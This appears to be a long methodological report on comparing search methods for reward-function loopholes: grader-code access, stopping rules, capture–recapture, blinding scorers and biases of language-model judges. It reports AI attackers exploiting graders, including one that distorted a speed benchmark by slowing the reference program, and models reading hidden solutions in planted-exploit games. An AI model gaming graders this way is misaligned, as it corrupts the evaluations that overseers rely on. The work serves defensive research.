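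Zeng and colleagues tested three models with and without access to the grader's code. On the original version of Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 43.5% of attempts without the code and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 23.2%. With the code, Gemini was slightly ahead, 83.3% to 82.4%. On KernelBench, after the researchers had isolated the grader, Gemini had about two successes in 159 attempts without the code and Sol had none. With the code, Sol succeeded in 96.9% of attempts and Gemini in 74.2%. Results without the code are therefore a poor guide to which model is the better attacker with it.

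Enumeration methods often need different information, which makes them hard to compare fairly. A checklist that goes through each term of the reward requires the reward code, while someone searching freely may only need to try things. If only the checklist group has the code, the trial measures the combined effect of the checklist and the code. The cleanest solution is to test each method with and without the code. That doubles the size of the trial, but it shows whether the checklist helps people who already have the code.

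Organisers who can run only one version should show searchers everything if they want to repair the reward function, but only what the system will see if they want to predict what it will exploit during training. Zhong and colleagues add that access to the code can partly make up for a weaker attacker, which helps a team prepare for models that don't exist yet. On one KernelBench task, attackers with the code twice found an exploit that distorted the speed measurement by slowing the reference program, while no attacker found it in 49 attempts without the code.

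Starting material counts as information too. AFLFast's large lead on nm disappeared when Klees and colleagues started both fuzzers from a valid file instead of an empty one, with medians of 24 and 23 crashes. In a loophole trial, the starting material is the example exploits in the prompt or briefing. Organisers should give all searchers the same examples, and preferably repeat the trial with a different set.

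### One search or many rounds

Another decision is whether searchers keep attacking the same grader or attack a repaired one after each success. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches. In the one-off version, attackers had 45 attempts to collect up to 15 successful attacks, and a model then repaired the grader once. In the repeated version, a model repaired the grader after each successful attack, and the search continued on the repaired grader for up to 15 rounds.

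Claude Opus 5 then attacked the results with access to the code, and succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after the one-off repair and 63.1% after the repeated ones. Dropping the checks that protect legitimate solutions lowered the one-off figure to 72.5%, but also made the grader reject more honest work. Repairing loopholes as they are found stops searchers from finding the same one again, which probably explains much of the advantage. The repeated version also involves many more repairs, so the comparison doesn't show which version gives more protection for the same money.

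Returns also diminished here. Opus's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% over the first two rounds, or nearly 10 percentage points per round. Over the last five rounds it fell from 67.0% to 63.1%, or less than 1 point per round. Extrapolating from a trial that stopped after two rounds would greatly overestimate the value of further ones.

A stopping rule can make a search look complete when it isn't. Zhong and colleagues ended a search after three failed attempts in a row. On KernelBench, attackers without the grader's code reached this point after 2 rounds, or after 5 if they had repairs from other tasks. Attackers with the code reached it after 8 rounds, and those who also had the repairs had not reached it after 14. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt will still fail three times in a row about 34% of the time. Organisers should therefore apply the same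 stopping rule to every method and treat the end of a search as weak evidence that no loopholes remain.

### People working alone and in groups

People often search freely by brainstorming in a group, while one person can work through a checklist alone. A trial that compares a brainstorming group with individuals using a checklist mixes the effect of working together with the effect of the method.

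In *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?* (1958), Taylor, Berry and Block had some people brainstorm in groups of four and others alone. They then combined the lists of those who had worked alone into sets of four, counting each repeated idea once. These "nominal groups" produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had met.

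Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found that groups lost output mainly because only one person can talk at a time. Fear of criticism and leaving the work to others explained only a small part of the loss. When the researchers made people in separate rooms take turns to speak, output fell sharply.

A count of ideas can include invalid loopholes, and a group might be better than people working alone at rejecting mistakes or combining two harmless flaws into an exploit. In the software inspection experiments, though, meetings to combine the reviewers' lists didn't raise the detection rate. It seems best to have people search alone under every method and to pool their reports afterwards. If the organisers want to test group discussion, they can add it to every method.

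The number of participants can change which method finds more loopholes, even when the total person-hours are equal. The two earlier discovery curves show this if people search independently and all the loopholes a method can find are equally easy. One person with 16 hours finds 15.1 loopholes with the structured method and 12.0 by free search. Four people working 4 hours each still find 12.0 between them by free search. With the structured method, however, each person spends 2 hours on set-up, which leaves 8 person-hours for searching, enough to find 20(1 − *e*^(−0.8)) = 11.0 loopholes. The structured method now finds fewer than free search because four people each do the set-up. This comparison is fair if every user needs the training, but not if one person could have prepared the material for all four.

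### Comparing groups of different sizes

Participants drop out and agents crash, so a trial may end with more searchers for one method than another. Rarefaction, a technique from ecology, corrects for this by estimating how many distinct items a smaller random sample would have contained. The previous comparison of search methods for language models used this approach with equal-sized samples of individual failures. A loophole trial can sample people or runs instead.

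Suppose that *N* people used a method and *k* of them found a particular loophole. In a random group of *n* of these people, the chance that at least one found it is:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. Adding this up over all the loopholes gives the expected total for a group of *n*.

For example, suppose 12 free searchers found 24 loopholes and 6 checklist users found 20. Of the 24 loopholes, 10 had one finder each, 8 had three and 6 had six. A random half of the free searchers would include at least one finder of a given loophole with probability 0.5, 0.909 or 0.999, respectively. Six free searchers would therefore be expected to find 5.0 + 7.3 + 6.0 = 18.3 loopholes, fewer than the 20 that the six checklist users found.

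In Rajan's three runs, for example, one run finds an average of 28.3 vulnerable tasks, two find 33.0 and all three find 35. With one searcher, the rarefied total is the average per searcher, and with everyone included it is the pooled total. Organisers should plot the totals for all the group sizes in between, because rarefaction curves can cross too. Rarefaction doesn't correct for differences in hours, skill or information, and it can't show what a larger group would have found.

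### Estimating what nobody found

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between searches to estimate how many items all of them missed. Ecologists developed it for counting animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of a second catch already have marks. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ loopholes with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

*n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

In an earlier invented example, a checklist found 12 real loopholes and free search found 8, with 4 in common. Free search therefore found a third of the checklist's loopholes. If its 8 are also a third of all loopholes, there are 24 in total. The two methods found 16 between them, so about 8 remain unfound.

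This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, every loophole is equally easy to find, all the reports are valid, and nobody repairs the reward function between the searches. It also assumes that the scorers matched the reports correctly. If they overlooked one of the four matches, the estimated total would rise from 24 to 32, and the number still unfound from 8 to 15.

Loopholes are rarely equally easy to find, and this usually makes the estimated total too low. Both searches find the obvious ones, so the overlap is large and the list looks nearly complete. In Rajan's results, which are a mild case, any two of the three runs shared 23.7 vulnerable tasks on average. That gives an estimated total of about 34, but the three runs together had already found 35. If two people instead divide the reward function between them, their finds will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far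 too high.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured what happens when such assumptions fail. The study used the overlap between three incomplete records to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log. In one simulated setting, the 95% intervals contained the true number 94.6% of the time with exact matching, but only 40.1% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. In another test, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record could not show. This reduced the figure to 18.7%, but the intervals were barely wider, so the output gave no sign of the problem.

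The same study shows why the searches should be of different kinds. On a live system, outages interrupted two of the logs at the same time. The ranges estimated from those two logs contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269. Both counts leave out another 23 runs, which Theodoro excluded because of problems with the data. By analogy, two copies of one model with the same prompt probably miss the same loopholes, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many remain. A person with a checklist and an agent attacking the grader would be a better pair.

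*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely further searching is to find something new. The chance that the next report describes a new loophole is roughly the share of reports so far that describe a loophole nobody else has reported. If 6 of 40 valid reports describe loopholes that appear only once, the chance is about 15%.

The same reasoning works for whole runs. On average, each of Rajan's three runs found two vulnerable tasks that the other two missed, so a fourth run would probably add two at most. This estimate holds only for the same attacker with the same information. Repeating the older model's attack might also have stopped producing new tasks after a few runs, with far fewer than the 35 that the newer model found.

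## Blinding the people and models that score

Scorers can favour one method even when both get the same hours and information. Blinding means hiding from scorers which method produced a report. It matters because the people who run a trial have often designed the structured method themselves and expect it to do well, while an experienced engineer may think checklists are for beginners.

A scorer's expectations can affect four decisions. When judging validity, they may accept a doubtful report because they trust its source. When matching, they may see two similar entries as separate insights or as one repeated idea. When rating severity, they may imagine worse consequences for one method's findings. When deciding how long to look for duplicates, they will probably go through free search's entries a second time if they expect it to be repetitive.

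A scorer's small biases can add up to a clear win for one method, even when no single decision looks unreasonable. Suppose a checklist and free search each produce 18 entries of the same quality. In each list, 12 entries are clearly valid, although 4 of those are duplicates that are hard to spot, and the other 6 are borderline. A scorer who expects the checklist to win accepts 4 of its borderline entries and finds 2 of its duplicates. The same scorer accepts 2 borderline entries from free search and, after a second look, finds 3 duplicates. The checklist then scores 12 + 4 − 2 = 14, and free search scores 12 + 2 − 3 = 11.

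*Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias afterwards, so organisers have to prevent it before scoring begins.

### Evidence from medical trials

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues measured the bias directly in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. They collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and another from the unblinded ones. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios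 were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerated the treatment effect by 36%.

Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors did, and the difference was larger in the treatment groups (421 versus 649) than in the control groups (563 versus 686). As a result, the treatment groups had 25% fewer failures than the control groups by the unblinded count, but 5% fewer by the blinded count.

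Very few wrong verdicts were enough to cause this bias. In the typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of the patients would have removed it. In a pool of 42 loophole reports, 3% is about one.

Blinded and unblinded assessors also agreed on 78% of patients in the typical trial, so good agreement doesn't rule out bias. Suppose two scorers disagree on 9 of 40 loophole reports. If one accepts 5 of the 9 and the other accepts the remaining 4, their totals differ by 1. If the split is 8 to 1, their totals differ by 7, even though the rate of agreement is the same.

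Similar reviews found the same bias for other outcomes. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective rating scales.

Comparisons between trials give less clear results. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of the same treatments that didn't. Across 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), or no bias on average. Moustgaard and colleagues say that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that other differences between the trials may have hidden its effect, and they still recommend it. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates comparisons within a trial as more reliable than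 those between trials. That seems right here, since two assessments of the same patients differ in little except the assessor.

The medical trials are probably better evidence that unblinded scoring biases loophole trials than of how large that bias is. Deciding whether a doubtful report describes a real loophole takes judgement, much as deciding whether a wound has healed does. But medical assessors may meet the patients and hope that the treatment works, while a loophole scorer reads text and may not care which method wins. Scorers can also run some exploits, which leaves less to judgement, whereas Hróbjartsson and colleagues included no trials with clearly objective outcomes. The bias also varied a lot, and in 6 of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were not more optimistic than the blinded ones. These results therefore don't justify subtracting 36% from a method's score. But if the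 scorers were not blinded, readers should distrust any lead that one or two changed verdicts would reverse.

### Disagreement without a stake

Scorers disagree even when they have no favourite method. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same recordings of four usability tests. Together they found 93 problems, but only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one. Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems, and no problem was on all four lists.

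In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen later reviewed eleven studies and found the same disagreement among both novices and experienced evaluators, for both cosmetic and severe problems, and even when evaluators followed a strict procedure. They attribute it to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem.

A larger experiment gave similar results. In *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, Capra (2006) asked 44 practitioners and students to report on one ten-minute recording. Agreement was 37% for all problems and 50% for severe ones. Controlling the material does increase agreement, which MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts at an average of about 59% when evaluators watch the same videos and about 17% when little is the same.

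These figures probably exaggerate how much loophole scorers would disagree, because the evaluators had to notice the problems themselves, while scorers work from a finished list. Severity ratings are a closer comparison, and Capra found 57% agreement on which problems were severe.

Blinding can't remove this kind of disagreement, but organisers can stop it from favouring one method. Suppose a checklist and free search each produce 20 equally good reports. If the checklist's reports go to a scorer who accepts 70% and the free-search reports go to one who accepts 50%, the checklist gets 14 accepted reports and free search gets 10, only because the checklist's scorer was more lenient. Every scorer should therefore judge reports from both methods, and ideally every report.

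### Why structured methods are hard to hide

Deleting the method's name from each report is rarely enough to blind scorers. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, prompted GPT-4 to check two apps against ten usability principles and to list at least two problems per principle. Their sample responses open with the name of a principle, such as "Recognition rather than recall". Even without these names, scorers would recognize the method from a list of twenty or more problems in the order of the principles. They would also recognize reports from checklist users in a loophole trial if those users answered the questions in order and repeated the checklist's wording.

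Reports from free search can also reveal the method that produced them. An AI agent's report may contain file names and scores, and a person's may begin with how they came across the problem.

Some clues to which method produced a finding are in the finding itself. A report that a driving reward ignores passenger comfort sounds like an answer to a checklist question, and a working attack on a grader looks like an agent's work. Medical researchers have the same problem, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because X-rays showed ceramic material from the treatment. Organisers can reduce the problem by having someone else test every testable report, whichever method it came from, and giving scorers the results in the same form.

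### A blinding procedure

Someone who won't score the reports should prepare them. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The preparer rewrites every report in the common format, with plain vocabulary, a neutral tone and a similar length. They cut checklist terms, model names and remarks about how the searcher found the loophole.
2. A second person compares the two versions and marks anything that the preparer added, lost or made more certain. Where possible, the report's author confirms the new version.
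3. The preparer replaces the method labels with random codes and keeps the key until scoring is over.
4. They shuffle the whole pool, in a different order for each scorer, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same reports.
5. They add controls, meaning known duplicates and known invalid reports. Half start in each method's usual style, and all go through the same rewriting.
6. At least two scorers work independently. The organisers fix in advance how many times each scorer goes through the pool looking for duplicates.
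7. After giving their final verdicts, the scorers guess which method produced each report and say why.

The preparer usually knows or can guess the source of each report, and might write up one method's entries more clearly than another's. The second person checks for this. Hróbjartsson and colleagues used a simpler form of masking to assess the design of the trials in their review: they blanked out the results in the trial reports, and colleagues who had not seen those results judged most of the trials. Blanking out text is safer than rewriting it because nothing can be added, but it doesn't work when the style of every sentence reveals the source.

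Controls show how often scorers make mistakes with each method's reports. Suppose the pool contains ten invalid controls in each style, and the scorers accept five in the checklist style and one in the free-search style. Even if style made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 14% of the time, so ten controls of each kind can reveal only large differences. A more sensitive test presents the same control in both styles and gives each version to half of the scorers. A consistent difference between their verdicts can then come only from the style. The organisers remove all the controls before counting.

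Researchers who compare methods should also publish how they blinded the scorers, with a few reports shown before and after rewriting. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 18 trials in which assessors rated the patients. The investigators in all 18 said that the assessors were blinded, but those in five didn't say how.

When rewriting a report, the preparer may drop a detail that distinguishes two exploits, and the scorers may then merge them. Rewriting also hides an advantage of some structured methods, whose clearer reports let engineers act more quickly. Capra graded the evaluators' reports on how well they described problems and found no correlation between the grades and the share of problems found. Organisers can likewise measure clarity separately, by giving engineers the original reports after the blind scoring and timing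 the repairs.

### Reading the guesses

The share of correct guesses is misleading when one method has more reports. Suppose the pool contains 12 checklist reports and 30 from free search. A scorer guesses "checklist" for 8 of the 12 and for 9 of the 30, so 29 of the 42 guesses are right (69%). Always guessing "free search" would be right 71% of the time, yet this scorer can partly tell the two kinds of report apart, since they guessed "checklist" for 67% of the checklist reports and only 30% of the others. With successful blinding, these two shares should be about equal, and a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

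If scorers guess the source of findings more often than chance, something revealed it, and the reasons they give for their guesses may show what it was. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a trial in which assessors' guesses were linked to the participants' real groups, possibly because participants had accidentally revealed something. If loophole scorers mention a particular phrase, the person preparing the findings can remove it and new scorers can judge the pool again.

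A scorer may correctly guess which method produced a report and still score it fairly. For example, a scorer who believes that checklists work better may guess "checklist" for every strong report. If the checklist did produce stronger reports, many of those guesses would be right, even though the scorer judged each report on its merits. The controls help to distinguish this from bias, because a scorer who accepts more invalid reports in one style is responding to the style. Guesses near chance are reassuring only if there are enough reports to detect a leak of the method's identity.

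### Language models as scorers

Irrelevant features of a text can change a language model's verdicts, even if the model has no stake in the result. In most tests of this, a model picks the better of two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran such tests on seven models. They sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, then subtracted that rate from the rate of change after an edit. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the two models from 2024, but at most 6 for the five from 2026.

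Other measurements are less reassuring. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), whose judges include older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, the judges favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found the strongest position bias in small, cheap models. But newer models can also be unreliable on long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory judgements on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed. Organisers should therefore not use a model to compare two whole lists of loopholes. When they use a model to match two reports, they should run it with the reports in both orders and send any contradiction to a person.

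The effect of length now depends on the model. In PRIMEAPE, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers much more than people did, while two other models favoured them slightly less. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 models marked down a better answer when it was padded. A checklist template that adds stock sentences to every entry could therefore raise its users' scores with one judge and lower them with another. Emotional tone and invented citations also still affected the 2026 models. These findings support rewriting reports to a similar length and in a neutral tone for model judges as well as human ones.

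A second model is a weaker check than it may seem. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return probabilities instead of text, and these tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts as the language models did, with a correlation of 0.95.

### When one model both finds and scores

Many model judges also favor their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias can also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of this in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, so a related model is not an independent scorer.

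Much of the measured self-preference may not be favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model which gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it poorly. They replaced each judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the judgement. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A smaller bias remained in some models.

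In a loophole trial, a model that misunderstands what the designers want will submit invalid reports and then, as a scorer, accept them for the same reason. Removing the labels can't prevent this. Even if the model is equally lenient with every report, the method that submits more invalid reports will gain more false findings on average. For example, if the model accepts 30% of all invalid reports, and free search submitted 20 of these while the checklist submitted 5, free search gains 6 false findings on average and the checklist gains 1.5.

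Organisers should use a scorer from a different model family than the searchers, and run the exploits wherever they can. They can also use Roytburg and colleagues' control, which gives the scorer some invalid reports that it wrote and some that another model wrote. If the scorer accepts more of its own reports, it favours its own work, but if it accepts many of both, it is a poor judge.

### Agreement between model reviewers

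Rajan's audit of training data shows how much a count can depend on the reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 first judged the 169 programs that had differed from the reference fix on an input in the problem report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the same programs without seeing those verdicts. Rajan's figures imply this table:

| | Sonnet: wrong | Sonnet: harmless or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus: wrong | 56 | 4 | 60 |
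| Opus: harmless or unclear | 32 | 77 | 109 |
| Total | 88 | 81 | 169 |

The two models agreed on 56 + 77 = 133 cases, or 79%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each reviewer had given the same number of each verdict, but at random. Opus called 35.5% of the cases wrong and Sonnet 52.1%, so *p*ₑ = 0.355 × 0.521 + 0.645 × 0.479 = 0.494. Kappa is (0.787 − 0.494) ÷ (1 − 0.494) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

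Kappa is most useful when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the earlier example, the model that called every pair of reports different agreed with people 93% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa can't measure agreement between people who search for problems, because calculating it requires the number of items that both rejected, and nobody can count the problems that both overlooked.

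Kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements affect the total. Rajan's reviewers disagreed on 36 cases, and in 32 of them only Sonnet called the program wrong, so Sonnet counted 88 wrong programs and Opus 60. If the 36 had split evenly, both would have counted 74, but kappa would have been almost the same, at 0.57. If Opus had scored one method's reports and Sonnet the other's, the second method could have appeared to find nearly 50% more loopholes, even if the reports were equally good. Organisers should publish the full table of both reviewers' verdicts as well as kappa.

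Of the 873 programs in the audit, 6.4% count as wrong if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. Rajan's main figure, from Opus alone, is 6.9%. A new instance of Opus, which saw none of the earlier verdicts, reviewed a random 40 of the 169 cases. It agreed with the first review on 90% (kappa 0.77) and with Sonnet on 88% (kappa 0.74). In that sample, Sonnet and the new instance both agreed with every "wrong" verdict from the first review, which supports the lower end of the range.

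All the reviewers were models from one family, which had also written the scripts that tested the programs, and no person labelled any of the cases. If these models share a blind spot, they would agree on the same wrong labels and the mistakes would go unnoticed. People could settle the 36 disputed cases in a day or two, but to find shared mistakes they would also have to label some of the 133 cases on which the reviewers agreed.

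## How the rules together can reverse the winner

A hypothetical trial with a cleaning robot shows how these rules combine. The robot earns reward for collecting dirt, for each room it finishes, and when the floor looks clean in its camera images. It loses reward for running its motors. One group of reviewers searched this reward function with a structured method, and another searched freely. The scorers merged the reports into seven root causes. In the table, the chance of use is the estimated probability that a robot trained on this reward would exploit the defect.

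| Root cause | Severity | Chance of use | Structured method: reports (exploits) | Free search: reports (exploits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: the reward pays for dirt collected, not dirt removed | Moderate | 0.9 | 3 (2) | 8 (4) |
| R2: the cleanliness bonus relies on the robot's own camera | Severe | 0.2 | – | 4 (3) |
| R3: the motor cost depends on one reading a minute | Minor | 0.8 | 1 (1) | – |
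| R4: damage costs the robot nothing | Moderate | 0.5 | – | 2 (1) |
| R5: the robot decides when the shift ends | Moderate | 0.9 | 2 (1) | – |
| R6: the sensor cannot tell dirt from belongings | Moderate | 0.5 | 2 (1) | – |
| R7: the room bonus counts any space behind closed doors as a room | Minor | 0.5 | 1 (1) | – |
| Total | | | 9 (6) | 14 (8) |

The designer then read all seven and confirmed only R1, R2, R4 and R5 as real loopholes. The structured method took 10 hours, including 4 hours of set-up, and free search took 4 hours.

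| Score | Structured method | Free search | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 9 | 14 | Free search |
| Exploits | 6 | 8 | Free search |
| Root causes | 5 | 3 | Structured |
| Root causes weighted 1, 3 and 9 by severity | 11 | 15 | Free search |
| Root causes weighted 1, 2 and 3 | 8 | 7 | Structured |
| Weights 1, 3 and 9, times chance of use | 8.2 | 6.0 | Structured |
| Root causes the designer confirmed | 2 | 3 | Free search |
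| Root causes per hour, with set-up | 0.50 | 0.75 | Free search |
| Root causes per hour, without set-up | 0.83 | 0.75 | Structured |

Free search wins on five of these scores and the structured method on four, although every score is calculated correctly from the same reports. An advocate of free search could truthfully write that it found more exploits and more confirmed loopholes, and more root causes per hour of work, while an advocate of the structured method could truthfully write that it found more root causes and that their total expected damage was higher.

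Free search leads on exploits because its users kept returning to two defects, R1 and R2, which account for seven of its eight exploits. Nine of its 15 weighted points come from R2 alone, and those nine shrink to 1.8 when scorers multiply by the chance of use.

The designer's verdict matters just as much, because it removes three of the structured method's five findings and none of free search's three. The designer may have good reasons, such as expecting owners to pick up their belongings before the robot starts. But the designer might also have found R6 more worrying if it had come with a working demonstration.

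A broad fix would change the numbers again. Making the reward depend on an outside inspection of the whole floor at a fixed time would block R1, R2, R5 and R7 together. Organisers who allow such a fix would count three root causes for the structured method and two for free search.

### The break-even weight

Suppose a minor finding counts as 1, a moderate one as *m* and a severe one as *s*. The structured method found three moderate and two minor root causes, so it scores 3*m* + 2. Free search found two moderate and one severe, so it scores 2*m* + *s*. Free search wins when 2*m* + *s* > 3*m* + 2, which simplifies to:

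*s* > *m* + 2

Free search wins if one severe loophole is worth more than one moderate and two minor ones together. It therefore wins with weights of 1, 3 and 9 (9 points against 5) but loses with weights of 1, 2 and 3 (3 points against 4). If each level is worth *r* times the one below, free search wins when *r*² > *r* + 2, which is true when *r* is above 2. When *r* is exactly 2, the methods tie at 8 points each.

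The threshold is much higher if the scorers also multiply by the chance of use. The structured method then scores 2.3*m* + 1.3 and free search 1.4*m* + 0.2*s*, so free search wins only if *s* > 4.5*m* + 6.5. With *m* at 3, a severe loophole would have to be worth more than 20 minor ones.

Both results depend heavily on R2. If the scorers had rated it moderate, free search would score 3*m*, which is less than 3*m* + 2 whatever the weights. If they had kept the severe rating but estimated its chance of use at more than 0.44 instead of 0.2, free search would win with weights of 1, 3 and 9. An error of that size is easy to imagine, since the rate at which language models read a hidden solution in games with planted exploits ranged from 0% to 56% across models.

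If only confirmed root causes count and the scorers ignore the chance of use, free search scores 2*m* + *s* and the structured method scores 2*m*, so free search wins with any positive weight for severe loopholes. If the scorers multiply by the chance of use, free search scores 1.4*m* + 0.2*s* and the structured method scores 1.8*m*, so free search wins only if *s* > 2*m*.

### Two usability experiments with opposite results

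Usability researchers had a dispute of this kind in the 1990s. *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four techniques on HP-VUE, a graphical interface for UNIX. Four usability specialists inspected it separately, relying on their experience. A professional tester watched six people use it. A team of three software engineers checked it against 62 guidelines, and another team of three did a cognitive walkthrough.

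| | Specialists | User test | Guidelines | Walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 152 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Valid problems after merging | 105 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems in the most severe third | 28 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Average severity, from 1 to 9 | 3.59 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 3.44 |
| Person-hours, with training | 35 | 199 | 86 | 43 |
| Total severity per person-hour | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Jeffries and colleagues concluded that the specialists' inspection gave the best results at the lowest cost. A year later, Karat, Campbell and Fiegel reported almost the opposite. In their experiment, user testing found the most problems, including relatively severe ones that the other techniques missed, and took no more time per problem than they did.

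Gray and Salzman (1998), in *Damaged Merchandise?*, reviewed both experiments and three others. Karat and colleagues had randomly assigned 48 people to user tests, individual walkthroughs or walkthroughs in pairs, and repeated the comparison on two office systems. The walkthroughs combined realistic tasks with guidelines. Gray and Salzman consider the study a model for experiments inside a company, although the statistics did not account for differences between participants.

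They criticized Jeffries and colleagues much more strongly. The specialists had two weeks to inspect the interface at their own pace, while the engineers apparently did their evaluations in one sitting. Two members of the guidelines team already had 40 and 20 hours of experience with the interface. The raters could also tell which problems came from the user test, because the tester used phrases such as "users had trouble". Jeffries and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the test's severity ratings.

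Gray and Salzman were most concerned that the differences between techniques could be due to chance. So few people used each technique that one unusually good or bad evaluator (a "wildcard", in their term) could produce the whole difference. They also objected that most of the five studies counted every reported problem as a success, so false alarms raised a technique's score.

### How much the counting rules explain

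The specialists lead in the number of problems mostly because their four lists were pooled, while every other technique produced one list. The specialists averaged 152 ÷ 4 = 38 reports each, and the user test and the guidelines team also produced 38 each. After the raters removed invalid reports but before they merged duplicates, the specialists averaged 30 problems each, compared with 32 for the user test and 35 for each engineering team.

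The reversal is even sharper when findings are weighted by severity. With their four lists pooled, the specialists lead the user test by 28 to 18 in the most severe third, 53 to 29 in the top two thirds and 105 to 31 overall. Under the dominance rule, the user test therefore can't come out ahead with any weights for these bands that rise with severity. But the user test leads the average specialist at all three levels. It would still lead if all 16 of the specialists' duplicates were in the most severe third, which would give the average specialist 11 problems in that third, 17 in the top two thirds and 30 overall.

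A company with only one specialist should go by the average, but it should also consider the time involved, since the average specialist spent less than 9 hours and the test took 199.

Other counting rules couldn't reverse the pooled result. The most productive specialist apparently found 42 valid problems, so the specialists would stay ahead of the other techniques even if findings were merged very liberally. The user test's low score per hour also doesn't depend only on how Jeffries and colleagues counted preparation. Counting just the 30 hours that its six users spent learning and using the interface would give the test about 4 points of severity per hour, still well below the specialists' 12.

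Counting set-up time does change the order of the two engineering teams. The walkthrough team produced more severity per hour than the guidelines team, 3 to 2, when all the hours were included, but the guidelines team was ahead, 6 to 3, when the time spent learning the interface was left out. Jeffries and colleagues published both figures because the techniques were intended for the product's own developers, who would already know the interface.

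Scorers also need a rule for problems that people find without using the method. Jeffries and colleagues asked evaluators how they had found each problem, and the guidelines team attributed only 13 of its 35 to applying a guideline. The test and the walkthrough each had 30 problems attributed to the method. Woolrych and colleagues cite the guidelines result as evidence that a published method doesn't determine what its users find. Frøkjær and Hornbæk, in *Studying usability evaluation to improve its practical utility*, describe similar evidence from diaries. At least 10 of 20 participants identified problems before reading about their technique or while first looking round the website.

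In a loophole trial, crediting a checklist with everything its users report shows what an organisation would get from giving people the checklist. Crediting it only with loopholes that a question prompted comes closer to measuring the questions, but people may misremember what prompted an idea. Comparing checklist users with a free-search group is a better way to estimate what the checklist adds.

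Counting rules explain less of the result that Karat and colleagues reported. According to Gray and Salzman, user testing found 21 significant problem areas that both kinds of walkthrough missed, while the walkthroughs found only 3 that testing missed. Weighting would put the walkthroughs ahead only if those 3 counted for more than the other 21. Pooling can't explain testing's lead either, because the two kinds of walkthrough together had twice as many individuals or pairs working independently as testing did.

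The unit of counting did affect a smaller result in the same experiment. Karat and colleagues counted separate instances of problems and concluded that pairs did better than individuals in some areas. When they grouped these instances into problem areas, the averages for pairs and individuals were identical. Pairs found more significant problem areas than individuals on one system (an average of 3.83 to 3.00) and fewer on the other (2.33 to 2.83).

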